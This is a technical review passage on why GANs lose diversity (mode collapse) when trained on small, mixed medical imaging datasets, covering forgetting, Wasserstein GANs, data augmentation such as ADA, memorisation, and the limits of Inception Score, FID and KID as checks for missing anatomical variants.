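A GAN's training loss cannot confirm that the generator covers the real distribution, because the discriminator may do no better than guessing even when the generator has far fewer distinct outputs than that distribution. Collecting more real images does not change this, since the limit comes from the discriminator's size. The proof also covers Wasserstein GANs as people train them in practice.

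The theorem is a weak explanation for lost anatomy, though. One of the discriminators in Lin and colleagues' experiments had 4.3 million weights. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives more than 430 million images even before the logarithm, far more than any hospital has. The replayed images are also a random sample of real ones, so they would include every common variant at about its true rate. The theorem shows that a discriminator could fail to distinguish the images of a generator with few distinct outputs from real ones, but not that training tends to find such a generator or that it would leave out a fifth of patients. Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up study that found low diversity in trained GANs by looking for near-duplicates, but low diversity could have any of the causes discussed here.

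Experiments on discriminator size have given mixed results. In the digits test, doubling the discriminator's relative size raised an ordinary GAN's coverage from 31 modes to 628 in one set of runs and from 79 to 488 in the other. On the grid of 25 clusters, however, Lin and colleagues varied the number of weights about tenfold and saw little effect. Enlarging the discriminator is the obvious remedy, but with medical data a large network can memorise a small set of scans.

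Arora and colleagues trained up to five generators and five discriminators together in a method they called MIX+GAN. On small photographs, the mixture reached an Inception Score (an early measure of image quality and variety, where higher is better) of 7.72, compared with 7.34 for a single GAN with about as many weights. But some members of the mixture tended to drop out during training, so the researchers had to add a penalty to keep them all in use. They also acknowledged that existing GAN objectives could not enforce high diversity.

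### Forgetting

In the ring experiment, the generator cycles back to clusters whose imitations the discriminator had already learned to reject. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, conjectured that the discriminator forgets. Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A discriminator trains on only the latest of the generator's images, so nothing preserves its ability to reject earlier ones.

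Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, tested whether the discriminator forgets earlier generated samples. They tracked its scores for a fixed set of old generated digits from update 10,000 to update 200,000. An ordinary GAN's discriminator scored the digits more or less at random over time, sometimes as real and sometimes as generated. When the training data formed a ring of eight clusters, the discriminator at update 3,500 classified the points generated at update 3,000 as real.

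They also showed how forgetting could keep a GAN collapsed. When all the generated points sat close together, the discriminator could separate them from the real data without learning what the real clusters looked like. Its score rose with distance from the generated points, which pushed almost all of them in the same direction, so they moved as a group. For the points to spread out, the score would need a separate, broad peak at each real example, so that different points would climb towards different peaks.

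Several remedies follow from this account. Momentum, which blends each weight update with earlier ones, preserves some old information. Liang and colleagues reported that protecting the weights most important to earlier tasks improved GANs with little extra computation. Thanh-Tung and Tran also tried counting real images ten times as heavily as generated ones in the discriminator's loss. On small photographs, this raised the average Inception Score from 2.05 to 3.38 and made results much more consistent between runs. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (2021) dismisses such proposals as simplistic. Its own method adds discriminators during training so that each can specialize in a few classes.

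Forgetting probably contributes to collapse without being necessary for it. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed mild collapse in a GAN that did not forget. Its discriminator's output peaked at every real digit, but the peaks were so narrow that most generated images fell in the flat regions between them, where the generator received no useful signal. Their clearest cases of forgetting also came from small, fully connected networks trained without momentum. A convolutional GAN trained on faces forgot much less, although one trained on more varied photographs still had the problem. Momentum does not always prevent the problem either. Metz and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser with momentum, and their ordinary GAN still moved from mode to mode around the ring.

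### The Wasserstein loss and what it leaves

The Wasserstein loss is probably the best-known remedy, and it addresses more than one of these causes, mainly the objective. When the real and generated images lie on separate surfaces, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 however close the surfaces are, so a small improvement in the generator does not reduce it. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, shrinks steadily as the surfaces get closer.

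A discriminator can estimate this distance only if its output never changes faster than the image does. The first Wasserstein GAN enforced this by clipping the discriminator's weights to a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipping can cause trouble even on toy data, and they replaced it with a gradient penalty. The discriminator in the resulting method, WGAN-GP, minimises

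$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[D(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[(\lVert \nabla D(u) \rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

The first two terms reward high scores for real images $x$ and low scores for generated images $y$. In the third term, $u$ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated image, $\nabla D(u)$ is the slope of the score at that point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the slope near 1, so the score climbs gradually from the generated image to the real one.

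This also helps prevent forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that, throughout training, WGAN-GP kept a peak in the discriminator's score at every real digit they examined. Two related penalties, which push the score's slope towards 0 instead of 1, did the same. All three gave clearly better and more varied digits than the ordinary loss.

But the Wasserstein loss does not heavily penalize a generator for omitting rare modes. If a variant makes up 5% of real scans and is a distance $d$ from the nearest variant the generator produces, omitting it can increase the loss by as little as 0.05$d$. This distance compares pixel values, and two angiograms that differ only in a thin communicating artery have very similar pixel values, so omitting a variant that matters a great deal to a surgeon can barely change the loss.

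WGAN-GP also still scores images one at a time. When Lin and colleagues ran a deliberately small version on the digits test, it covered 314 of the 1,000 modes. Packing two images raised that to 928 and packing four raised it to 966, so packing removed much of the collapse that the Wasserstein loss had left. Training the two networks in turns remains a problem too. Thanh-Tung and Tran cite a proof that the networks of the original Wasserstein GAN circle around the solution without reaching it.

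If mode collapse has several causes, combining remedies should work better than using any one alone. Cobbinah, Nunoo-Mensah and colleagues reached this view in their systematic review, *Diversity in Stable GANs*. They sorted remedies into changes to the architecture, changes to the loss, regularisation (extra constraints such as gradient penalties) and hybrids of these, and found the hybrids particularly promising. They also identified gaps in the evidence on medical imaging.

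StyleGAN2, which many medical studies use, is already a hybrid of this kind. Its standard version combines a gradient penalty at the real images with a simplified form of minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator also receives a measure of how much features vary across a small group of images. Yet StyleGAN2 almost entirely missed the blurred half of Kelkar and colleagues' mammogram textures, even though that half had plenty of examples.

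## Why small and mixed clinical datasets make it worse

Kelkar and colleagues simulated their mammogram textures, so they could generate 100,000 training images. Few hospital datasets are nearly that large, and a small training set adds another cause of lost diversity, because the discriminator can memorise it.

### When the discriminator memorises

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, measured discriminator overfitting in BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN, on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. When they kept only 10% or 20% of the training photographs, the discriminator's accuracy on the training data rose to nearly 100%, and its accuracy on held-out data fell below 30%. The discriminator was now separating its training images from all other images, including real ones it had not seen.

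Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, followed the same process in StyleGAN2 by training it on subsets drawn from 70,000 photographs of faces. Training began the same way at every subset size, but then the discriminator's scores for training images and generated images drifted apart and FID began to rise, sooner with fewer images. Meanwhile, the discriminator scored real faces it had not seen more and more like generated ones.

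If a generator at this stage starts to produce plausible angiograms with neither communicating artery, the discriminator may score them as low as malformed images unless they closely match a training scan. The generator then gets no useful signal to keep making them. Karras and colleagues also found that the signal passed back to the generator came to depend on only a handful of features. The generator could then produce nonsense as long as it got those features right. Its images may deteriorate, or they may drift towards the training images, which are the only ones that still score well, and either change makes them less varied.

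Shrinking the discriminator, which should make it memorise less, helps only a little. Zhao and colleagues cut both of BigGAN's networks to a quarter of their usual number of channels and improved its best FID on a tenth of the photographs from about 40 to 29. Augmentation, described below, brought the full-sized networks' FID to 22. Karras and colleagues found that a smaller discriminator was generally worse for StyleGAN2 and still overfitted.

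### Augmenting without changing the output

People who train image classifiers usually reduce overfitting with augmentation, which means randomly flipping, shifting, rotating or recolouring the training images. The obvious ways of doing this fail in a GAN. If only the real images are augmented, the generator learns to reproduce the augmentations, including blanked-out squares and odd colours. Zhao and colleagues also tried augmenting both real and generated images, but only while updating the discriminator. The discriminator then classified more than 90% of augmented images correctly but identified fewer than 10% of unaugmented generated images as generated, so it gave the generator no useful training signal.

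Their solution, DiffAugment, applies the same kind of random transformation $T$ to every image the discriminator receives, during the generator's updates too. With the original GAN objective, this gives

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(T(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(T(G(z))))]$$

$T$ has to be differentiable so the training signal can pass back through it to the generator. Zhao and colleagues mostly used small shifts, blanked-out squares and changes in colour. With these transformations, StyleGAN2 produced good images from sets of only 100 photographs, but each set showed a single person, a single cat or only pandas, so there was little variety to lose.

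Karras and colleagues developed nearly the same method independently and added a way to set its strength automatically. In adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), each transformation in a fixed list is applied with probability $p$ and otherwise skipped. Even a low $p$ changes most images. With 18 transformations and $p = 0.2$, only about 2% would pass through untouched. To decide whether $p$ should rise or fall, ADA uses the signal

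$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the discriminator's raw score for a training image, positive for "real" and negative for "generated". If the scores are positive half the time, $r_t$ is 0, and if they are always positive, it is 1, which indicates complete overfitting. The target is 0.6, or 80% positive scores. Starting from $p = 0$, the program checks the signal after every four batches (256 images) and moves $p$ up a little if $r_t$ is above the target, or down if it is below. This doesn't require setting aside any real images, an advantage when there are only a few hundred.

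The generator can learn to make clean images even when the discriminator hardly ever receives one. If ADA always turned each scan by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, upright and sideways scans would both end up with a quarter in each orientation, and the discriminator couldn't detect a generator that made sideways scans. At $p = 0.8$, however, upright scans stay upright 40% of the time and end up in each of the other orientations 20% of the time. A generator of sideways scans would give a different mixture, so the discriminator could still detect the error. In general, an augmentation doesn't leak into the output if different distributions of images always remain different after it, even if it can't be undone on a single image.

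A difference that exists in theory can still be too small for a GAN to learn from. In experiments by Karras and colleagues, generated faces were always upright when $p$ was below about 0.85, and they suggest 0.8 as a practical limit. With 2,000 training images, ADA exceeded that limit towards the end of training, and FID had started to worsen earlier, when $p$ passed about 0.5.

Strong augmentation might hide some kinds of collapse. In the rotation example, it shrinks the gap between the two generators' shares of upright images from 100 percentage points to 20. If two scanners differ mainly in contrast, random contrast changes should also make it harder for the discriminator to detect that images from one scanner are missing. Neither group tested this. Both judged their methods mainly by FID and similar scores, which mix fidelity with diversity.

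Augmentation is one remedy for an overfitted discriminator. *Deceive D* (2021) proposes another, which is to mislabel some generated images as real during training. This lowers the discriminator's confidence but, like augmentation, doesn't add any patients to the dataset.

### Thousands of slices, a few dozen patients

An image count can overstate how much variety a medical dataset contains. Karras and colleagues used 1,944 pictures of breast cancer tissue, but these were partly overlapping crops from only 162 microscope images. ADA reduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a relative of FID that suits small samples better, from 0.090 to 0.003. That is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of how well the generator would cover tissue from other patients.

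CT and MRI datasets have the same problem because one scan yields many two-dimensional slices. Neighbouring slices are often nearly identical, and all the slices from one scan show the same patient's build and disease and come from the same scanner. In *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) trained generators on 23,478 brain slices from 313 patients, about 75 per patient. One earlier study they list used 2,178 abdominal CT images from 30 patients.

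Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that such grouped data are worth when estimating an average. For $N$ patients with $m$ slices each,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between slices from the same patient. Suppose a hospital has 20 patients with 200 slices each, or 4,000 images. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those images are worth about 40 independent ones. For anything that is the same in all of a patient's slices, such as the make of scanner, $\rho$ is 1 and they are worth 20.

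Suppose that 5% of patients have some condition. In a group of 20, that is one patient. The GAN gets 200 images from this person, but they all show one body, one stage of the disease and one scanner. Flipping or recolouring them only yields more views of the same lesion. A GAN that repeatedly reproduced this patient would match the training set's 5% rate exactly but give a diagnostic program almost no information about how the condition varies. A random sample of 20 patients also has a 36% chance of including nobody with the condition.

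The experiments on photographs therefore make small medical datasets look safer than they are, since 2,000 photographs of faces usually show far more people than 2,000 brain slices do. Checks for overfitting can also mislead if a researcher holds out random slices instead of whole patients. Most held-out slices will then have a nearly identical slice in the training set, so a discriminator that has memorised its training patients may appear to generalise.

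### Rare classes and several scanners

Class labels let a GAN's user request images of a rare disease, but they don't ensure that those images will vary. In *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization*, Rangwani, Jaswani and colleagues (2022) trained class-conditional GANs on photographs in which the most common class had 100 or 1,000 times as many images as the rarest (5,000 versus five in the most extreme case). The GANs produced varied images of common classes but only a single pattern for some rare ones, even with DiffAugment and another method designed for limited data.

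The collapse coincided with a change in the few weights that were specific to each class. Most of the generator's weights serve all classes. At each layer, the features $x$ are first standardised using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then class $y$ has its own scale $\gamma_y$ and shift $\beta_y$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \gamma_y\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_y$$

Rangwani and colleagues arranged each class's $\gamma_y$ values in a matrix and tracked its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. When a rare class collapsed, the norm of its matrix rose sharply. The discriminator's norms, which can reveal a more general collapse, stayed normal.

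They then added a penalty on these norms, about 20 times as strong for a class with five images as for one with 5,000. The penalty made images of the rare classes more varied and improved FID by about 25% on average. This suggests that the runaway weights help cause the collapse, although Rangwani and colleagues claim only a correlation. Rangwani's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2024), repeats the finding but also reports that the penalty made GANs mix up classes on large datasets. All these tests used photographs, so it is only a plausible guess that the same mechanism affects scans.

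Some medical evidence suggests that imbalance harms conditional GANs. In *Towards Data-Efficient Medical Imaging*, Ma, Stathaki and Lazarou (2025) tried a single conditional StyleGAN3 for several classes, but class imbalance lowered the quality of its images, so they trained a separate generator for each class. Their brain MRI generators still did badly, with FIDs above 100, which they attributed to limited and imbalanced data. *Flow Matching with Optimized Subclass Priors for Medical Image Augmentation* (2026) describes rare groups of patients as hard to reproduce for conditional generators other than GANs too, especially when one broad disease label covers several distinct appearances.

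Different scanners and protocols divide the data further. For example, *Cross-Domain Adversarial Augmentation* (Soad, Rafiuddin and colleagues, 2026) trained a GAN on only 679 chest X-rays. These came from various imaging devices and from patients who differed in disease (including COVID-19, SARS and MERS) and in other ways. In a collection like this, some combinations of disease and device may have one patient or none. If everyone with a rare disease was scanned on the same machine, a GAN cannot learn which features come from the disease and which from the machine. Adding a second hospital's scans would help, but it would also give the GAN another mode to cover, and Kelkar and colleagues' StyleGAN2 missed a mode of this kind.

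### Twelve generators for one dataset

Training a separate generator for each group prevents a common class from crowding out a rare one, but it leaves each generator with fewer images. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) used a public collection of 6,000 brain MRI images, 5,000 of them for training. The collection has four classes (glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour) and three viewing planes. Noriega Cedeño trained a separate StyleGAN2 with ADA on each of the twelve combinations, at 128 × 128 pixels, so each generator had only 310 to 521 training images.

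The collection has no patient identifiers, so the number of patients in each set is unknown. If each person contributed five slices, the smallest set would represent only 62 people. The test set also contained exact copies of 104 training images and hundreds of near matches, so the images are not all independent.

With so few images, ADA can push $p$ high enough for augmentations to leak into the generated images. Noriega Cedeño therefore left out rotations, shifts and blanked-out squares, and allowed left-right flips in only two of the planes. In the third, the sagittal plane, which shows the head from the side, a flip swaps the face with the back of the head, so a leak could produce confused anatomy. The precaution is sensible, but Noriega Cedeño did not compare it with the full set of augmentations to test whether it helped.

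All twelve generators appear to have covered very little of their training data. Their recall, which estimates the share of real images that lie near generated ones, ranged from 1.0% to 8.6%. Noriega Cedeño's rule for choosing the final version of each generator may explain part of this. It first kept the versions in the best FID band and only then considered recall, so it could reject a more varied version. These results suggest that ADA does not guarantee coverage, although the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) credits it with eliminating overfitting even on small datasets.

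### How much the number of images matters

In *Medical Imaging Complexity and its Effects on GAN Performance*, Cagas, Ko and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of dataset size. They trained StyleGAN3 and SPADE, a GAN that generates images from masks, on samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 images from each of three datasets: chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs, and colonoscopy images of polyps. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,500 images lowered FID by an average of 48% for StyleGAN3 and 31% for SPADE, though SPADE stopped improving after about 1,000 images.

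They also scored the complexity of every real image with delentropy, a measure based on how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The chest X-rays had the narrowest range of complexity and the lowest FID at 2,500 images, while the polyp images had the widest range and the highest FID at every size. This pattern fits the idea that a mixed dataset needs more images than a uniform one, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

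The effect of size is harder to interpret. Every StyleGAN3 run lasted 100 epochs. If an epoch means one pass through the training set, as it usually does, the GANs trained on 500 images had a fifth as much training as those trained on 2,500. Some of their disadvantage could then come from stopping early rather than overfitting. FID was also the only metric, so the study can't separate a loss of variety from a loss of image quality.

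### Uniform anatomy, and copying instead of collapse

A GAN may need fewer images to learn scans than to learn photographs, because scans vary less. Chest X-rays, for example, all show two lungs and a heart in roughly the same place. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022) supports this. It estimated the intrinsic dimension of datasets, which is the number of independent ways their images vary, and found that it was generally lower for radiological images than for photographs.

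But the same paper found that neural networks generally had more difficulty learning from the radiological images. A follow-up, *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), suggests a likely reason. It compared seven radiology datasets with four sets of ordinary photographs and found that the medical ones usually had higher "label sharpness", meaning that images with different labels could look more alike. Both studies concern classification, but the same difficulty probably applies to GANs. Because anatomy is so uniform, a GAN can easily reproduce the typical scan and still leave out the small differences that distinguish a rare variant.

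Similar training images also make copying more likely. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When Do GANs Replicate?*, trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on between 200 and 30,000 photographs of faces, flowers or bedrooms. They counted a generated image as a copy if its pixels almost exactly matched those of a training image. The share of copies fell exponentially as the training set grew, and also as its intrinsic dimension rose. So a set of similar scans may be easier to memorise than an equally large set of varied photographs.

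Copying and deterioration seem to occur at different training set sizes. Human raters in Feng and colleagues' study gave good marks to images generated from very small training sets, though most were copies, and to images generated from large ones. Quality was worst at intermediate sizes, where the GAN had too many images to copy but too few to learn the distribution. This may explain why *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports that, with simple artificial data, smaller training sets left the generated samples further from the training samples, which is the opposite of copying. Nobody has located these ranges for medical scans, so a hospital with 2,000 slices can't assume it faces only one of the two problems.

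Akbar and colleagues compared how much StyleGAN and a diffusion model tend to copy their training images. They trained both on brain MRI and chest X-rays, generated 1,000 images from each model and found the training image that correlated most strongly with each generated image. A correlation of 1 means the two images have the same pattern of brightness. The table shows the average correlations.

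| Training set | Diffusion model | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 23,478 brain slices from 313 patients | 0.985 | 0.930 |
| 91,271 brain slices from 1,195 patients | 0.957 | 0.919 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays | 0.879 | 0.838 |
| 5,216 chest X-rays | 0.853 | 0.844 |

The diffusion model's brain images were nearly copies of particular training slices, especially when it was trained on fewer patients. The version trained on fewer patients also had the best FID of all eight models, 15.9, so a good FID did not rule out copying. The difference between the diffusion models and the GANs was much smaller for the X-rays, which Akbar and colleagues describe as coming from different patients. They suggest that the similarity of neighbouring slices encourages memorisation, though the brain models also had more weights.

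According to Akbar and colleagues, StyleGAN copies less because its generator never receives a training image. This can only be part of the explanation, because Feng and colleagues got near-exact copies from StyleGAN2 with ordinary training. The StyleGAN results also don't show a consistent effect of dataset size, since the average correlation was slightly lower with 1,300 X-rays than with 5,216.

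The test measures only how close each generated image is to a training image, so these results do not show that StyleGAN captured more of the variety among patients.

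## Single-number scores: Inception Score, FID and KID

The older Inception Score, FID and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) are three common scores that reduce a set of generated images to a single number. Medical papers often treat a good value as evidence that a GAN has not collapsed. All three scores can get worse when a generator loses variety, but a generator that has lost nearly all of its variety can still get an excellent value on any of them.

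### The Inception Score

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* proposed the Inception Score as a cheap substitute for asking people to judge images. It uses the whole Inception-v3 network, including the last layer, which gives each image $x$ a probability $p(y|x)$ of belonging to each of 1,000 everyday categories $y$. Averaging these probabilities over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, the overall mix of categories. The score is

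$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))]\big)$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of generated images and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the categories of one image and the overall mix. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrote this as

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the overall mix of categories, which is highest when every category is equally common. $H(y|x)$ is the average uncertainty in the classifier's prediction for a single image. The score therefore rises when the classifier labels each image with high confidence and the images are spread evenly over the categories. It ranges from 1 to the number of categories, which is 1,000 for the standard network.

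Suppose the score used a classifier that sorts angiograms by whether they show both posterior communicating arteries, one or neither, and that is always certain. The highest possible score would be 3. Real scans, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, would score 2.87. A GAN that made the first two variants equally often and never made the third would score 2, so the score can reveal a missing class. But a GAN that made only three distinct images, one per variant and equally often, would score 3, more than the real scans, despite total intra-class collapse. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) also objects that one good image per class is enough for the maximum score. The score is also calculated without real images, so the wrong mix of variants can score higher than the right one.

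*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* reported that partly collapsed models had relatively low Inception Scores. That is plausible for GANs that lose whole classes of photographs, but medical images rarely fit the classifier's categories. In *An improved multi-scale gradient generative adversarial network*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained three GANs on nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides. The 27 Inception Scores all fell between 1.00 and 1.10, while the FIDs ranged from 32 to 469. Each set of images held only one type of tissue, so even a perfect generator would probably have scored close to 1.

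Retraining the classifier on medical images helps only if its categories are relevant to the evaluation. Jang, Yoo and Hong (2022), in *Assessment and Analysis of Fidelity and Diversity*, adapted Inception-v3 to lung CT scans by training it to predict whether the patient survived. With two categories, the maximum Inception Score was 2. Real scans scored 1.30, and images from two very different GANs scored 1.12 and 1.18.

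The Inception Score can rank real images below generated ones. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues reported a score of 2.36 for real photographs of bedrooms, lower than the scores of all eight GANs they trained on such photographs. Barratt and Sharma raised the score of one GAN's images to 900 by making small changes to the pixels, without making the images look more natural. There is little reason to use the Inception Score on medical images, and no reason to use it to test for mode collapse.

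### Calculating FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to bring real images into the comparison. The software first extracts the usual 2,048 Inception-v3 features from every real and generated image. It averages each feature over the real images, which gives a list of means, $m_r$. It also calculates their covariance matrix, $C_r$, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The generated images give $m_g$ and $C_g$ in the same way. Then

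$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of means. In the second, $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $(C_r C_g)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C_r C_g$ when multiplied by itself. With a single feature, the whole formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2$$

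where $s_r$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations.

This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. Inception features are not Gaussian, because, as Bińkowski and colleagues point out, they are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero. FID is still a valid comparison of means and covariances, but a value of zero shows only that those match.

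The 2017 paper tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated photographs. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. These tests are good evidence that FID responds to poor images, but little evidence of how it responds to missing kinds of image, because none of them removed a kind of face.

### Very different generators, equal scores

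A made-up example with one feature shows how mode collapse affects FID. Suppose 90% of patients have an ordinary anatomy, for which the feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The other 10% have a variant, for which it follows a Gaussian with mean 4 and the same variance. Across all real scans, the feature then has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 2.44 (standard deviation 1.56). The table shows the FIDs of six generators, assuming enough images to measure each one exactly.

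| What the generator produces | Mean | Variance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary anatomy | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Both groups at the right rates, with every image shifted by 0.69 | 1.09 | 2.44 | 0.48 |
| Both groups at the right rates, with one repeated image for each | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
| A single Gaussian with neither group's shape | 0.4 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Only two images, with feature values −1.16 and 1.96, equally often | 0.4 | 2.44 | 0 |
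| Exact copies of the real scans | 0.4 | 2.44 | 0 |

The first two generators have the same FID, although the first omits a tenth of the patients and the second omits none and might only get the contrast slightly wrong. The third has a much better FID than either, despite having no variety within either group. The fifth gets a perfect score even though it produces only two distinct images.

With 2,048 features, a generator would need at least 2,049 distinct images to match a full covariance matrix, and a trained GAN is unlikely to match it by chance. But the weakness in the first two rows still applies. A small change in brightness can shift hundreds of features slightly, and the combined effect may well exceed that of removing an anatomical variant that affects only a few features.

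FID also loses sensitivity quickly as a variant becomes rarer. If the variant made up 5% of patients instead of 10%, dropping it would give an FID of 0.15. At 1%, the FID would be 0.007, the same as shifting every image by 0.09. The FID falls roughly with the square of the variant's frequency, and in this example a variant a tenth as common has only about a sixtieth of the effect.

One remedy is to calculate a separate FID for each disease, as *CheXGenBench* (2025) does for chest X-rays. Lost variety within a disease found in 1% of patients is then much more likely to show, because the score compares only images of that disease. This requires labels and leaves far fewer real images for each calculation.

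### Why a few hundred patients are too few

FID calculated from a limited number of images is too high on average. For example, a perfect generator has a true FID of zero, but two samples never have exactly the same means and covariances, and any chance difference makes the calculated FID positive.

For one feature the error is small, averaging about 1.5 times the feature's variance divided by $N$ for $N$ generated images and an exactly known real distribution. But a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If a hospital has 300 scans, their covariance matrix can show variation in at most 299 independent directions and none in the remaining 1,749. A small sample from a perfect generator can therefore get an FID similar to that of a large sample from a collapsed one.

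Bińkowski and colleagues measured the error in FID by comparing real training and test photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Even with 10,000 images, FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew.

Using the same number of images for every generator does not make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that

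$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_N$ is the average score with $N$ generated images, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with an unlimited number, and $K$ differs from one generator to another. Suppose generator A's FID is 20 + 50,000/$N$ and generator B's is 22 + 20,000/$N$. With 5,000 images each, B looks better, at 26 to A's 30. With 50,000 images, A looks better, at 21 to B's 22.4. Chong and Forsyth found a reversal of this kind between two DCGANs that differed only in their training run. The Inception Score has a similar problem in the other direction, since small samples make it too low.

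A wrong FID ranking can also be consistent across repeated trials. Bińkowski and colleagues simulated two sets of 2,048 features with true FIDs of 1,123 and 1,115. With 50,000 samples, the set with the worse true FID got the better score in all 100 trials. The ranking was correct only with 100,000 samples.

In another example, more relevant to mode collapse, they compared a perfect generator with one whose single feature varied slightly too little. The less varied generator had the better FID on average, though the difference was trivial. With 100 images and a standard deviation 1% too low, its expected score was 0.0149, against 0.0150 for the perfect generator.

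Saad, Rehmani and O’Reilly (2023), in *Assessing Intra-class Diversity and Quality of Synthetically Generated Images*, reached the opposite conclusion, that sample size has no significant effect on FID and a few hundred images are enough. They trained DCGANs on chest X-rays, retinal scans and pictures of clothing, all only 28 pixels wide. The scores hardly changed whether they used a quarter of the images, all of them, or a number in between (roughly 300 to 1,200 for the X-rays).

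Their result does not support such a general rule. If a GAN's images are poor, the true distance can be large enough to hide the bias, and they suggested that limited quality or the tiny image size might explain the result. A few hundred images may be enough to show that a GAN is bad, but not to choose between two good ones or to show that one of them has lost a variant.

### Extrapolating to unlimited images

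FID is nearly linear in $1/N$, so Chong and Forsyth could extrapolate it to an infinite sample. They generated 50,000 images, calculated FID for 15 sample sizes from 5,000 upwards, fitted a line and took its value at $1/N = 0$. This estimate of $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is also known as FD-infinity. It would be 20 for generator A above and 22 for generator B. They checked the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were accurate.

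Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution, so some bias could remain in theory. But the remaining error appeared very small in Chong and Forsyth's tests.

Deo and colleagues describe FD-infinity as capturing "worst-case divergence" and rare deviations. They misread the method, which extrapolates ordinary FID and gives rare cases no extra weight. FD-infinity would give the same six scores for the six generators in the table.

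The correction also addresses the limited number of generated images but not the limited number of real ones. A hospital can generate 50,000 images in an afternoon, but it cannot extrapolate from 300 patients to an unlimited number. Chong and Forsyth held the real images fixed, so FD-infinity measures the distance to those particular scans. A generator that copied the 300 scans would score zero, which is better than the score of one that perfectly matched the whole patient population.

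### KID

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed KID as an alternative that avoids the bias. It starts from the same Inception features but compares images in pairs, using a kernel, a formula for how similar two images are:

$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the feature lists of two images, $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of their matching features, and $d$ is the number of features, usually 2,048. For $m$ generated images $x_i$ and $n$ real images $y_j$,

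$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two generated images and of two real ones. The last term is minus twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average.

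The sums leave out the comparison of each image with itself, which would inflate the similarity within each set. This makes KID unbiased for any number of independent images, real or generated, so it also avoids the bias from a limited number of real images that FD-infinity leaves. Individual estimates can be slightly below zero. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images.

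KID also compares more than means and covariances. With one feature, multiplying out the kernel gives

$$\mathrm{KID} = 3\Delta_1^2 + 3\Delta_2^2 + \Delta_3^2$$

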